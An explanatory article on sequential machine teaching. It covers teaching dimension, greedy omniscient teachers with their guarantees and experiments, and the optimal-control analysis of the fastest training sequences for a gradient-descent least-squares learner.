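# Optimal teaching of machine learners: choosing training sequences, greedy heuristics, and their use in attacks

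## What does it mean to teach a machine learner, and why does order matter?

A machine-learning algorithm takes in data and produces a model, which is a set of numbers used to turn an input into a prediction. For example, a model might use the text of an email to predict whether it is spam. Machine teaching is the reverse problem. A teacher starts with a target model and looks for data that will make a particular algorithm, the learner, produce it. The teacher can be a person or a program, with good or bad intentions, and the mathematics is the same in each case.

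Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples a teacher needs to identify a target. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, drew attention to the wider problem of finding the best training set for any given algorithm and target, with human education as one application. Most early work dealt with learners that take in all their data at once. Many modern learners, including those behind neural networks, process data in small portions and update after each one. The order of examples matters for these learners, and Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, made the choice at each step part of the teacher's problem. Sequential (or iterative) machine teaching means finding an ordered list of examples, called a training sequence, that takes a step-by-step learner to the target model quickly.

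### The learner as an update rule

Suppose a program estimates the price of a flat from its floor area, x₁, and its distance from the city centre, x₂. Its model is a pair of weights, w = (w₁, w₂), and it predicts the price w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x = (x₁, x₂). An example is a pair (x, y), where the label y is the price the flat sold for.

The loss measures how wrong the model is on an example. A common choice for predicting a quantity is squared error, ½(w·x − y)², which is zero when the prediction matches the label and grows quickly as the two part. The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. For squared error it works out as (w·x − y)x, the prediction error times the input. Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate η (eta) sets how short.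 One step of the learner is therefore

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t)·x − y)x

where w(t) is the model after t examples. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, use this learner as their main case, and they write the general one as w(t+1) = f(w(t), x, y). The function f is the update rule. The teacher cannot change f and acts on the learner only by choosing x and y.

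The formula constrains the teacher in two ways. First, an example moves the weights only along the direction of its x, so a flat whose second entry is zero does not change the second weight. Second, showing an example once multiplies the error on it by 1 − η‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the length of x. With η = 0.01 and an input of length 1, this removes one per cent of the error.

### Learning in reverse

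Zhu describes machine teaching as an inverse problem. Write A for the learning algorithm and D for the data. Learning goes forward from D to the model A(D). Teaching starts from the target w* and goes back to the collections D for which A(D) = w*. There are usually many of them, and the teacher wants the cheapest, which often just means the smallest. If the learner only has to come close, the teacher can trade accuracy against cost. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, write this as

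minimise over D:  ‖A(D) − w*‖² + c·|D|

with |D| the number of examples and c the price the teacher puts on each one. For many learners A(D) is itself the solution of a minimisation problem, namely fitting the data, so the teacher faces one optimisation wrapped around another. Even simple versions are NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large instance in a reasonable time.

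The right training data depend on the learner as much as on the target. Suppose the target is a line through the origin, y = wx, with slope w* = 1. If the learner fits by ordinary least squares, one point on the line is enough, such as (1, 1). Ridge regression penalises large weights, which pulls its estimate towards zero. From one example (x, y) it computes w = xy/(x² + λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1, the point (1, 1) teaches it a slope of ½, so the teacher has to overstate the label and show (1, 2) for it to learn a slope of exactly 1. If λ is really 2, the same point teaches a slope of ⅔, so the teacher must know the learner's λ to teach the target exactly.

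A teacher who already has w* often still needs training data, because they cannot copy w* straight into the learner. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a geologist who can sort rocks into igneous, sedimentary and metamorphic but cannot transfer the boundaries between them into a student's head, and so has to pick rock samples that convey them. Zhu reports a laboratory test in which people learned a simple categorisation from either a training set designed around a cognitive model of memory or a random one. People given the designed set later scored 72.5%, compared with 69.8% for those given the random set. The difference was statistically significant but small, and it depends on having a decent model of how people learn.

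The learner can also be a machine. Liu and colleagues give the example of model compression, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one and the person running the process can watch the small model's predictions while choosing what to feed it next. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) mentions one machine communicating a classifier to another. Zhu and colleagues also count it as teaching when the teacher knows how the finished model should behave but cannot write down its weights, like someone who can recognise the facts to extract from a web page but could not program the extraction.

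The last use is analyzing attacks. A spam filter that keeps adapting to new mail will also adapt to mail an attacker wrote to shift its threshold. Here the attacker is the teacher, and solving the teaching problem measures how much damage such data poisoning could do.

### How few examples can a teacher get away with?

The standard example is a learner that has to find a threshold between 0 and 1. Points below the true threshold are labelled 0 and points at or above it are labelled 1, without errors. The learner picks any threshold that fits the examples it has seen. Zhu and colleagues compare how many examples it takes to reduce the error, the distance between the learned threshold and the true one, to some small ε.

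- With random examples, n points lie about 1/n apart on average, and the true threshold is somewhere in one of the gaps. Reaching error ε takes about 1/ε examples.
- In active learning the learner picks the points and someone else supplies the labels. It can ask about the middle of the remaining interval and throw away half of it each time, which takes about log₂(1/ε) questions.
- A teacher shows two points, one just below the threshold and one just above, no more than ε apart. Two examples are enough however small ε is.

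For ε = 0.001 the counts are roughly 1,000, 10 and 2. The comparison is a little unfair because an active learner has to discover the threshold, whereas the teacher knows it from the start. The figures therefore measure how few examples someone needs to pass on knowledge and don't show how to acquire it.

Goldman and Kearns generalized this kind of count into the teaching dimension. Each target in a class of possible targets has a shortest list of labelled examples that fits it and no other member of the class. The teaching dimension of the class is the length of the longest of these lists. Goldman and Kearns also require each list to work for every learner that chooses a target consistent with the labels. Without that rule, the teacher and learner could agree on a code in which showing item seven means "target seven" whatever its label, and one example would be enough to teach any target.

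Thresholds are easy to teach under this measure. Dasgupta and colleagues note that over a finite set of points, the two points nearest the threshold, one on each side, identify it no matter how many points there are. (Over the whole continuous interval, no finite list identifies the threshold exactly, which is why the example above allows an error of ε.) Other classes are very hard to teach. Goldman and Kearns describe one in which a single concept labels every item positive, and each of the others labels exactly one item negative. With 100 items, a teacher of the all-positive concept has to show all 100, since each positive example rules out only one other concept. Without the all-positive concept, the teaching dimension drops to 1, because each remaining concept has its own negative item, which identifies it.

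The learner in that theory keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, whereas practical algorithms use optimisation to choose a single model. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (Liu and Zhu, 2015) works out the teaching dimension for several of these algorithms, including ridge regression and the support vector machine. The learner's built-in preference can help the teacher a lot. A support vector machine chooses the boundary that leaves the widest margin between two classes. Zhu and colleagues explain that two points can therefore teach it a flat boundary in a space of any dimension, provided that the boundary bisects the segment between them at a right angle.

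### Batch and sequential teaching

All of these lessons are unordered sets. A batch learner receives its whole training set at once, so the order of the examples doesn't matter. A sequential learner updates after each example, so the teacher also has to choose an order.

A single weight is enough to show the difference. The gradient-descent learner starts at w = 0 with η = 0.5 and receives the examples (x=1, y=1) and (x=1, y=0).

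| Order of the labels | After the first example | After the second example |
|---|---|---|
| y = 1, then y = 0 | 0 − 0.5(0 − 1) = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.5(0.5 − 0) = 0.25 |
| y = 0, then y = 1 | 0 − 0.5(0 − 0) = 0 | 0 − 0.5(0 − 1) = 0.5 |

A batch least-squares learner would end at 0.5, the average of the two labels, both times. For the sequential learner, the update rule when x = 1 becomes w(t+1) = (1 − η)w(t) + ηy, so each new example shrinks the influence of all earlier ones, and recent examples count for more.

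For a single pair, the gap between the two orders is η², which is only 0.0001 when η = 0.01. Order still matters for learners that take small steps, because the gaps add up over a long sequence. Training this learner on 100 copies of y = 1 and then 100 copies of y = 0 leaves it at about 0.23. Reversing the two blocks leaves it at about 0.63.

The two labels in this example contradict each other, but order can also matter when every label agrees with the target. This requires more than one weight, because with a single weight each example multiplies the distance to the target by a fixed factor, and factors can be multiplied in any order. For a case with two weights, let the target be w* = (1, 0), start at (0, 0) with η = 0.5, and use the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), both of which have the correct label 1. Showing (1, 0) first takes the learner to (0.5, 0) and then to (0.75, 0.25), about 0.35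 from the target. Showing (1, 1) first takes it to (0.5, 0.5) and then to (0.75, 0.5), about 0.56 away. Each example moves the weights along its own direction, and when the directions are neither parallel nor at right angles, the first update changes the size of the second.

For a sequential learner, Liu and colleagues define an iterative teaching dimension, the smallest number of examples, or rounds, in which the learner can efficiently learn the target. It depends on the learning algorithm, whereas the classical teaching dimension is defined for a class of models. Two learners that fit the same type of model by different optimisation methods can therefore need different numbers of rounds.

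Curriculum learning, an older and looser way of using order, presents easy examples first and hard ones later. It needs some notion of difficulty, but no target model and no calculation of how each example will affect the learner. It can conflict with teaching theory. On the threshold task, an analysis based on the teaching dimension selects the two examples right beside the boundary, while a curriculum starts with the clearest cases, far from it. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Mutlu and Zhu (2011) had people teach such a threshold to a robot and found three distinct strategies, one of which followed the curriculum principle.

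### Teaching as a control problem

In control theory, a system has a state, a controller applies an input, and the dynamics determine the next state from the current state and the input. Lessard and colleagues describe teaching in these terms. The teacher is the controller, the state is the model w(t), the input is the example (x, y), and the dynamics are the update rule f. Batch teaching is then a control problem with a single step, and sequential teaching is the problem of finding the smallest number of steps T for which w(T) = w*, starting from a known w(0).

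The teaching problem is trivial without limits on the examples. A teacher free to choose any numbers can set x = w* − w(0) and y = w(0)·x + 1/η, and the update rule then gives w(1) = w* after a single example. That example is absurd, since with η = 0.01 its label lies 100 above the learner's prediction. Lessard and colleagues therefore bound both parts of the example, ‖x‖ ≤ R_x and |y| ≤ R_y. With modest bounds and a small learning rate, the teacher can't reach a distant target in one step and has to steer the learner there over many.

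They also warn that the bounded problem is not easy. The update rule multiplies w(t) by x, which makes the system nonlinear, and the same example can move the learner a lot or barely at all, depending on where the learner is. Each example also determines where the learner will be when the next one arrives. A greedy teacher, which always picks the example with the best immediate effect, ignores this.

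## How does the greedy teacher choose the next example?

A greedy teacher shows the available example that would leave the learner closest to the target after one step. Liu and colleagues built their theory of iterative teaching around this rule. Their main version is the omniscient teacher, which knows the target w* and the learner's current weights, loss function, learning rate and features (the numbers that represent an input to the learner). They also describe a surrogate teacher and an imitation teacher, which work with less information.

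### Scoring an example

Write d = w(t) − w* for the gap between the learner's weights and the target, and g for the gradient of the loss on a candidate example. One step of gradient descent changes the gap from d to d − ηg. Expanding the squared length of the new gap gives

‖w(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖d‖² + η²T1 − 2ηT2,  with T1 = ‖g‖² and T2 = d·g

The current squared distance ‖d‖² doesn't depend on the next example, so the teacher only has to find the example with the lowest score η²T1 − 2ηT2. This score is the change in squared distance that the example would cause. If it is negative, the example moves the learner closer to the target, and at its lowest possible value, −‖d‖², the learner reaches the target exactly.

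Liu and colleagues call T1 the difficulty of the example. With squared error and inputs of length 1, T1 is the squared prediction error. For logistic regression, a classifier that gives each of two labels a probability, it is the square of the probability the learner gives to the wrong label. For a support vector machine, it is 1 if the example is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and 0 otherwise. In every case, T1 depends on the learner's current weights, not on the target.

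T2 measures the example's usefulness, which is how well the update it produces lines up with the remaining gap between the current weights and the target. An example with a large gradient is useless if it moves the weights at right angles to the gap, and harmful if it moves them away from the target. Even an update in the right direction can overshoot, which T1 penalises.

In a small example, the learner is at w = (0, 1), the target is w* = (1, 0), the loss is squared error, and η = 0.5. The pool has three inputs, each labeled with the target's prediction.

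| Input x | Label y | Gradient g | T1 | T2 | Score | Squared distance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 | 1.25 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 − 1 = −0.75 | 1.25 |
| (0.707, −0.707) | 0.707 | (−1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | 0.5 |

The teacher shows the diagonal example, which moves the learner to (0.5, 0.5) and cuts the squared distance from 2 to 0.5. The teacher would have to show both of the other examples to get the learner to the same point. The remaining gap has the same direction and half the length, so the teacher shows the diagonal example again in every later round.

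### The algorithm and what it costs

The omniscient teacher repeats the following steps:

1. Read the learner's current weights w(t).
2. For every example in the pool, compute the gradient at w(t), then T1, T2 and the score.
3. Give the learner the example with the lowest score.
4. Let the learner update, and stop if it is close enough to w* or the allowed number of rounds has run out.

If the teacher can construct examples instead of choosing from a list, step 2 becomes an optimisation problem. Lessard and colleagues point out that this problem is not convex when both x and y have bounds, so a solver may return an example that is better than similar ones but not the best possible.

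The greedy teacher looks only one step ahead because a pool of n examples allows n^T sequences over T rounds, which Liu and colleagues consider impossible to search. With 30 examples and 10 rounds, there are about 590 trillion sequences, while the greedy teacher computes 300 scores. Liu and colleagues accept that the result is not necessarily optimal, and Lessard and colleagues later found tasks on which the greedy teacher takes far more steps than necessary.

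Greedy teaching still usually takes much more computation than choosing examples at random, since every round needs a gradient for each example in the pool and a random choice needs only one. *Convergence Rates for Greedy Kaczmarz Algorithms, and Faster Randomized Kaczmarz Rules* (Nutini, Sepehry and colleagues, 2016) gives an exception in its study of an old method that solves a system of linear equations by correcting one equation at a time. This method is the same as teaching a least-squares learner with consistent labels, if each teaching step removes the whole error on its example. A step along one input doesn't change the errors on inputs at right angles to it, so the program only has to rescore the others. When most pairs of inputs are at right angles, greedy selection can take about as little computation as random selection.

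*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) uses a variant of the greedy rule to train neural networks built on attention, a mechanism that weighs the parts of an input against each other.

### Does it start with easy examples?

Liu and colleagues argue that the rule tends to produce an easy-to-hard curriculum. The score weights difficulty (T1) by η² and usefulness (T2) by 2η, so difficulty matters more when the learning rate is large, and training often starts with a large rate and lowers it over time. For a fixed rate, they argue that gradients are usually large at the start, which makes low difficulty more important, and small near the target, where usefulness matters more.

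This doesn't hold for every learner. Take squared error with labels that agree exactly with the target. The prediction error is then d·x, which gives T2 = (d·x)² and T1 = ‖x‖²(d·x)². The score simplifies to

−η(2 − η‖x‖²)(d·x)²

If all inputs have the same length and η‖x‖² is below 2, the example on which the learner is most wrong always has the lowest score, so the teacher picks the hardest example in every round. This happened in the table above, where the chosen example had the highest T1.

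A curriculum does appear with logistic regression, though mostly for a different reason than the one Liu and colleagues give. With labels of +1 and −1, usefulness is

T2 = p · y(w* − w)·x

where p is the probability that the learner gives to the wrong label. The second factor is how much more strongly the target favours the right label than the learner does. Let w* = (3, 0) and take two examples labelled +1, a clear one at (1, 0) and a borderline one at (0.2, 0.98).

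- A learner at (0, 0) gives the wrong label a probability of ½ on both. T1 is the same for both, so it plays no part in the choice. T2 is 1.5 for the clear example and 0.3 for the borderline one, and the teacher shows the clear one.
- A learner at (2.8, 0) is already confident about the clear example, with p = 0.06, and less so about the borderline one, with p = 0.36. T2 is now 0.011 for the clear example and 0.015 for the borderline one. With a learning rate of 0.01, the teacher shows the borderline one.

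At the start, the clear example was easy for the target model but no easier than the other example for the learner. In *Theory of Curriculum Learning, with Convex Loss Functions*, Weinshall and Amir (2018) define global difficulty as the best model's loss on an example, and local difficulty as the loss of the learner's current model. They think that confusing the two partly explains why some researchers recommend easy examples and others hard ones.

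For linear regression, expected progress in one step provably falls as global difficulty rises. It provably rises with local difficulty if global difficulty is held fixed and the step is small enough. Ideally, then, the learner should see examples that the best model handles well but the learner currently gets wrong. The proofs concern examples drawn at random from a given level of difficulty, and they assume that a label is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given amount.

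The score explains why global difficulty slows learning on average. Suppose the label differs from the target's prediction by ψ, with either sign equally likely. On average, this adds ψ²‖x‖² to T1 and nothing to T2. An omniscient teacher can do better than the average because it sees each label before choosing, so it can pick examples whose label errors move the learner toward the target faster.

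### Where the examples come from

The range of examples available to the teacher affects how fast it teaches as much as the selection rule does. Liu and colleagues compare several such ranges, each limiting the length of an input to some maximum R.

In synthesis-based teaching, the teacher can construct any input within this limit, so it can always choose an example that points along the gap, x = γ(w − w*), where γ sets the length. It can also attach any label in regression, but in classification the label must be one of the two classes.

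In combination-based teaching, the teacher has a fixed collection of inputs and can add them together in any proportions. This works as well as synthesis if the gap between the learner's initial weights and the target lies in the span of the collection (the set of all such combinations). Otherwise, no sequence will reach the target, because every update changes the weights by a vector in the span.

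A rescalable pool allows the teacher to stretch, shrink or flip a stored input but not to mix it with others. The teacher is now limited to the directions in the pool, and Liu and colleagues introduce pool volume to measure how well these cover the space:

V = min over w of max over x of (w·x)/‖w‖²

Here w ranges over the span of the pool. The proof rescales x to the length of w, which turns the ratio into the cosine of the angle between x and w. Pool volume is then the cosine of the angle between the worst possible gap and the pool direction nearest to it. It is 1 for synthesis and between 0 and 1 for a finite pool. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017) uses the same definition to describe how rich a pool is.

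A pool with only (1, 0) and (0, 1) has a volume of 0.707, because a diagonal gap is 45 degrees from both. Adding (0.707, −0.707) helped a lot in the worked example, but it leaves the volume at 0.707 because a gap along the other diagonal is still 45 degrees from the nearest direction. Adding (0.707, 0.707) as well raises the volume to 0.92. Coverage gets harder with more weights. For example, a pool with one input along each of 100 axes has a volume of only 0.1.

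The teacher can also leave the inputs to chance and choose only the labels. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teaching by Label Synthesis*, do this to avoid scanning the pool. For squared error, the greedy label is

y = (1 − λ)(w·x) + λ(w*·x),  with λ = 1/(η‖x‖²)

In the worked example, the input (1, 0) would get the label 2 instead of its true label 1. The learner would move to (1, 1), at a squared distance of 1 from the target instead of 1.25. They interpret the formula as another case of teaching from easy to hard, since λ grows as the learning rate falls and the label moves from the learner's own prediction towards the target's. This description is fair only while λ is below 1. With η = 0.01 and an input of length 1, λ is 100, and the assigned label is a hundred times as far from the learner's prediction as the true label is.

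### Never slower than random examples

The 2017 paper by Liu and colleagues gives two guarantees for the omniscient teacher. One of them, teaching monotonicity, compares it with a teacher that picks examples at random, when both teach learners with the same starting weights and learning rate.

Let r(w) be the squared distance from the target that remains after the best single step from w. The condition is that r(w₁) ≤ r(w₂) whenever w₁ is at least as close to the target as w₂. A learner that is ahead must therefore still be at least level after both have taken their best next step. If the loss and the available examples meet this condition, the greedily taught learner is never farther from the target than the randomly taught one.

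The proof is by induction. After one round, the greedy teacher's learner is at least as close to the target as the other learner, because the greedy teacher chose the best available step. Suppose this still holds after k rounds, with the greedy teacher's learner at w. The next greedy step brings that learner to a squared distance of r(w) from the target. The other learner starts the round no closer, so by the condition even its own best step can't bring its squared distance below r(w).

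The theorem covers only a rival that chooses examples at random, but this proof doesn't use the randomness. It would work against any sequence from the same examples, including the fastest one, so the condition is very demanding. Two learners at the same distance from the target must have the same r(w), which means the examples have to work equally well in every direction.

The three-example pool does not meet this condition. Learners at (0, 1) and (2, 1) are equally far from the target (1, 0), but the best step leaves the first at a squared distance of 0.5 and the second at 1.25. Liu and colleagues show that squared error meets the condition if the teacher can use every input up to length R. A finite pool generally won't meet it, and neither will a teacher with limits on its labels, because progress then depends on the learner's position as well as its distance from the target. When the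 condition fails, the greedy teacher may still beat random examples, but the theorem no longer guarantees that it will.

### A number of examples proportional to log(1/ε)

The other guarantee, exponential teachability, concerns the number of examples needed to bring the learner within ε of the target. For synthesis-based teaching, the condition is that from any w the teacher can construct an example x = γ(w − w*), no longer than R, with

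0 < γβ ≤ 1/η

where β is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction. The left side makes the step go towards the target, and the right side keeps it from overshooting. If ν > 0 is the smallest value of γβ along the way, every step multiplies the distance by at most 1 − ην, and the number of examples needed is at most

log(‖w(0) − w*‖/ε) / log(1/(1 − ην))

For squared error with correct labels, η = 0.01 and inputs of length 1, each step removes one per cent of the remaining distance. About 460 examples reduce the distance to a hundredth of its initial value, and 460 more reduce it to a ten-thousandth. Liu and colleagues prove the condition for squared and absolute error, and for the losses of logistic regression and support vector machines if the target has length at most 1.

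A rescalable pool gives the same kind of guarantee if the initial gap lies in the pool's span, but the upper limit on γβ becomes 2V/η. A step at an angle to the direction of the target brings the learner closer only if it is short enough, and the maximum length shrinks with the cosine of the angle. The number of examples needed still grows with log(1/ε), but is larger when V is small.

This guarantee is an upper bound on the number of examples. It doesn't show how close the greedy teacher comes to the best sequence, and it can be far above what is needed. In regression, for instance, a single exaggerated example is enough if the teacher can attach any label, as the previous section showed.

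Nutini and colleagues show that for consistent linear equations, random selection, like greedy selection, needs a number of steps proportional to log(1/ε) on average, so any difference in speed is in the constant. If each step removes the whole error on its example, the squared distance falls by a share equal to the squared cosine of the angle between the input and the gap. The greedy teacher gets the largest squared cosine in the pool, while random selection gets the average. With n examples, the largest is between 1 and n times the average, so in their bounds greedy selection ranges from no faster to n times faster than random selection.

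The advantage is greater when labels are noisy. At the target, T2 is zero for every example, but T1 is positive for any example whose label disagrees with the target. A random example therefore tends to push the learner away from w*, and at a fixed learning rate the learner keeps moving around w* instead of converging to it. A teacher that chooses the labels itself avoids this problem.

### Experiments with the omniscient teacher

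Most of the experiments by Liu and colleagues use an ordinary pool, where the teacher can't rescale the examples. Their exponential guarantee doesn't cover this case, so the results are evidence about the practical method, not the theorem. The experiments compare the methods at equal learning rates and by the number of updates, which leaves out the computation needed to scan the pool and to find w* beforehand.

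One experiment compared the sources of examples, using a linear regression learner with η = 0.0001 and a collection of 30 random points. Combination did exactly as well as synthesis with 2 features but much worse with 70, as expected, because 30 points span at most 30 of the 70 dimensions. Synthesis usually did best, and a rescalable pool beat an ordinary one.

**Gaussian data.** Liu and colleagues tested ridge regression, logistic regression and a support vector machine as learners. For the two classifiers, they drew 1,000 points per class from two overlapping Gaussian distributions in 10 dimensions and set η to 0.0001. All three learners converged much faster with the omniscient teacher than with random examples.

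They also ran a control to find out whether the gain came from the choice of examples or from their order. They collected every example the teacher had selected and trained a new learner on random draws from that set. The taught learner still converged faster, so they conclude that order matters. But the control may also change how often each example appears. A greedy teacher can show one example many times, as in the worked case above, while random draws are equally likely to pick any example in the set. The remaining gap could come from order, repetition or both.

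Selection seems to help by itself too. In another test, with points spread evenly around a circle, the learner converged faster on random draws from the selected set than on random draws from the whole pool.

Liu and colleagues also tested MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They reduced each image to 24 random features and taught a logistic regression to tell 0 from 1 and 3 from 5, with η = 0.001. The omniscient teacher was the fastest method. The digits it selected looked easy at first and became harder to read later, which they connect to curriculum learning. At this learning rate, the usefulness term (T2) has 2,000 times the weight of the difficulty term in the score, so T2 is the more likely cause of the pattern unless the feature vectors were very long.

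Liu and colleagues tested greedy teaching on the last layer of an image classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They first trained a network with six convolutional layers, which reached 83.5% accuracy. They then used its last layer, a 32 × 10 grid of weights, as the target for teaching a new last layer on top of the network's existing features. Of the methods they tried, the omniscient teacher lowered the training loss fastest. Test accuracy also rose very quickly, and they report that taught layers could end up more accurate than the layer from ordinary training.

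Although the features come from a neural network, the model being taught is a linear classifier with a convex loss. The teacher also needed the finished layer before it could start, so the experiment shows how quickly a student can learn a known layer, not how to find one with less work.

**Toys seen by infants.** The last experiment used video from cameras worn by four one-year-olds playing with toys. The task was to recognise which of ten toys the child was holding, and the omniscient teacher again beat random examples. The teacher tended to show long runs of similar images of one toy before moving to another, much like the order in which the children had seen them. This comparison with the children is qualitative. The teacher chose the order using only its scoring rule, which has no term that rewards similarity between neighbouring examples.

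## How is the fastest training sequence found?

The guarantee for greedy teaching puts an upper limit on the number of examples it needs, but a better sequence might need far fewer. Lessard and colleagues showed how to look for the shortest sequence when the learner fits least squares by gradient descent. They treat this as a time-optimal control problem, like getting a vehicle to its destination in the least time, and use methods that control engineers have developed over about 60 years.

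### The problem and why it is hard

The teacher knows the learner's starting weights w(0), the target w*, the learning rate and the limits on the examples. It has to find the smallest T, and a sequence of T examples, for which

w(T) = w*,  where  w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t)·x(t) − y(t))x(t)

with ‖x(t)‖ ≤ R_x and |y(t)| ≤ R_y at every step. Without these limits, one exaggerated example is enough to teach a least-squares learner. *One-shot Machine Teaching* (2022) proves that one example is also enough for logistic loss and hinge loss (the loss of a support vector machine) when the learner starts with all its weights at zero.

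The problem is hard even though the learner is linear. For a fixed example, the new weights are a linear function of the old ones plus a constant. But the teacher controls x, which appears twice in the update because it affects the prediction error and sets the direction of the step.

Suppose R_x = R_y = 1, the learner is at (1, 0), and the teacher shows the input (s, 0) with label 1. The first weight then changes by η(1 − s)s.

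- With s = 1, nothing happens, because the prediction already matches the label.
- With s = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.25η, which is the largest rise that any allowed example can produce.
- With s = −1, the weight falls by 2η.

The teacher can therefore push this learner eight times as fast towards the origin as away from it, so the shortest route may not be the quickest.

Like the greedy teacher's choice of a single example, the problem isn't convex, because the examples (x, y) and (−x, −y) cause the same step while their average, (0, 0), causes none. Lessard and colleagues know of no formula for the solution.

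To analyse the problem, they let the learning rate shrink towards zero. The weights then move along a smooth path, with velocity

dw/dt = (y − w·x)x

One unit of time in this continuous version corresponds to 1/η examples, so minimising the time is nearly the same as minimising the number of examples when η is small.

### Dynamic programming

One approach is to work out the shortest remaining time from every possible model. Call this V(w). It is zero at the target. If the teacher shows the best example for a short moment, the remaining time falls by exactly the length of that moment, and no other example can make it fall faster. In symbols,

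min over (x, y) of ∇V(w)·f(w, x, y) = −1  for every w,  with V(w*) = 0

where f is now the velocity above and ∇V is the list of slopes of V, one per weight. This is the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation. A teacher who has solved it only has to look up where the learner is and show the example that attains the minimum. The solution is therefore a policy: it gives the best example from any state, including states the teacher never expected the learner to reach.

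With small steps, the greedy teacher follows the same rule but uses the distance to the target in place of V. It would be optimal if the remaining time depended only on distance, but the example at (1, 0) suggests it doesn't.

The equation is hard to solve because it has to hold at every w. A grid with 100 points per weight has 10,000 points for two weights and 10²⁰ for ten. V can also have kinks where its slope is undefined, which requires a weaker notion of a solution. Numerical methods exist, but Lessard and colleagues judge that this approach takes too much computation and do not use it to compute their sequences.

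### Pontryagin's conditions

The Pontryagin Maximum Principle avoids the grid by describing a single path. It adds a second list of numbers, the co-state p(t), with one entry per weight. Along an optimal path, p equals ∇V where that slope exists, so each entry measures how much the remaining time would rise if that weight went up a little. The co-state and the velocity are combined in a function called the Hamiltonian:

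H = p·f(w, x, y) + 1

Any optimal path must meet four conditions:

- The weights start at w(0), end at w* and move with velocity f.
- The co-state changes at the rate dp/dt = −∂H/∂w.
- At every moment, the example (x, y) minimises H among all allowed examples.
- H is zero the whole way.

If p is ∇V, the last two conditions are just the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation restricted to the path. For least squares, the co-state equation becomes dp/dt = (p·x)x, and the example has to minimise

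(y − w·x)(p·x)

with a minimum value of −1.

The teacher knows w(0) but not p(0). The shooting method starts with a guess for p(0), runs the equations forward and checks whether the path hits the target. If the path misses, the method adjusts the guess and repeats the run.

The fastest path must meet these conditions, but a slower path to the target can meet them too, just as the slope is zero both at the lowest point of a valley and at a shallower dip nearby. When Lessard and colleagues taught a learner starting at (−2, 1) the target (1, 0), they found two starting co-states that met every condition. One path took 2.58 units of time and the other took 3.26, which is roughly 258 and 326 examples with η = 0.01.

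### The label and the five regimes

Lessard and colleagues deduced from the equations, without solving them, that the teacher can always set the label y to its limit, R_y. The expression (y − w·x)(p·x) is linear in y, so its minimum lies at one end of the allowed range, R_y or −R_y. Flipping the signs of both x and y leaves the step unchanged, so the teacher can replace any example labeled −R_y with one labeled R_y.

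This is also true for a learner that takes finite steps. Take any allowed example (x, y) and replace it with (ax, R_y), where a is a number between −1 and 1. The two examples cause the same step if

(w·x)a² − R_y·a + (y − w·x) = 0

The left side is R_y + y ≥ 0 at a = −1 and y − R_y ≤ 0 at a = 1, so it must be zero somewhere in between, and a suitable a always exists. For example, if the learner predicts 0 for x and the limit R_y is 1, training on x with the label 0.5 has the same effect as training on x/2 with the label 1.

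These labels generally disagree with the target model. For example, the target (1, 0) gives the input (0, 1) the value 0, but an optimal teacher using that input could label it 1. The sequence steers this learner to w*, but it could badly mislead another learner that assumed the labels were correct.

Once the label is fixed, only x is left to choose. Lessard and colleagues divide the solutions into five regimes according to the relative positions of w and p.

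| Regime | Weights and co-state | Best input | Movement of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | w is zero | Length R_x, opposite to p | Out from the origin |
| II | w and p point the same way | Length R_x, opposite to w | Straight to the origin |
| III | w and p point opposite ways, and ‖w‖ is at most R_y/(2R_x) | Length R_x, along w | Straight outwards |
| IV | w and p point opposite ways, and ‖w‖ is more than R_y/(2R_x) | Any allowed x with w·x = R_y/2 | Outwards, with some freedom to turn |
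| V | w and p do not lie on one line | Length R_x, in the plane of w and p | Within that plane |

Each path either stays in Regime V throughout or follows all or a consecutive part of the sequence II, I, III, IV. A long path of the second kind takes the learner straight to the origin and out the other side.

The boundary at R_y/(2R_x) marks where full-length inputs stop being the best way to move the learner outwards. For any example labelled R_y, the squared length of the weights changes at the rate 2(R_y − w·x)(w·x). This rate peaks at R_y²/2, when the prediction w·x is half the label. Near the origin, even the longest allowed input can't raise the prediction that high, so the teacher uses full-length inputs. Farther out, a full-length input along w would push the prediction past half the label and slow the learner down.

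No teacher can exceed this rate, which makes some optimal times easy to compute. Let R_x = R_y = 1 and teach the target (1, 0) to a learner that starts at the origin. The learner's weight vector takes ln 2, or 0.69, units of time to grow to length 0.5. Its squared length then has to rise from 0.25 to 1 at a rate of 0.5, which takes another 1.5, for a total of 2.19. Lessard and colleagues found that a learner starting at (0, 1) needs only 1.52, although it is farther from the target. Its weight vector already has the right length and mostly needs to change direction.

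### Why two dimensions are enough

Lessard and colleagues prove that some optimal path always lies in a plane through the origin. If w(0) and w* are not on one line through the origin, it is the plane that contains both. The teacher therefore needs only two numbers to describe each input, even if the learner has thousands of weights.

The argument is simplest in Regime V, where the quantity to minimise, (R_y − w·x)(p·x), depends on x only through w·x and p·x. The vector x is the sum of a part along w, a part in the plane of w and p at right angles to w, and a part perpendicular to that plane. The part outside the plane affects neither product but uses up some of the allowed length. If the part along w is fixed, the quantity is linear in the other in-plane part, with nonzero slope, so the teacher should put all the remaining length there and none outside the plane. The weights and the co-state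 both move along x, so neither leaves the plane.

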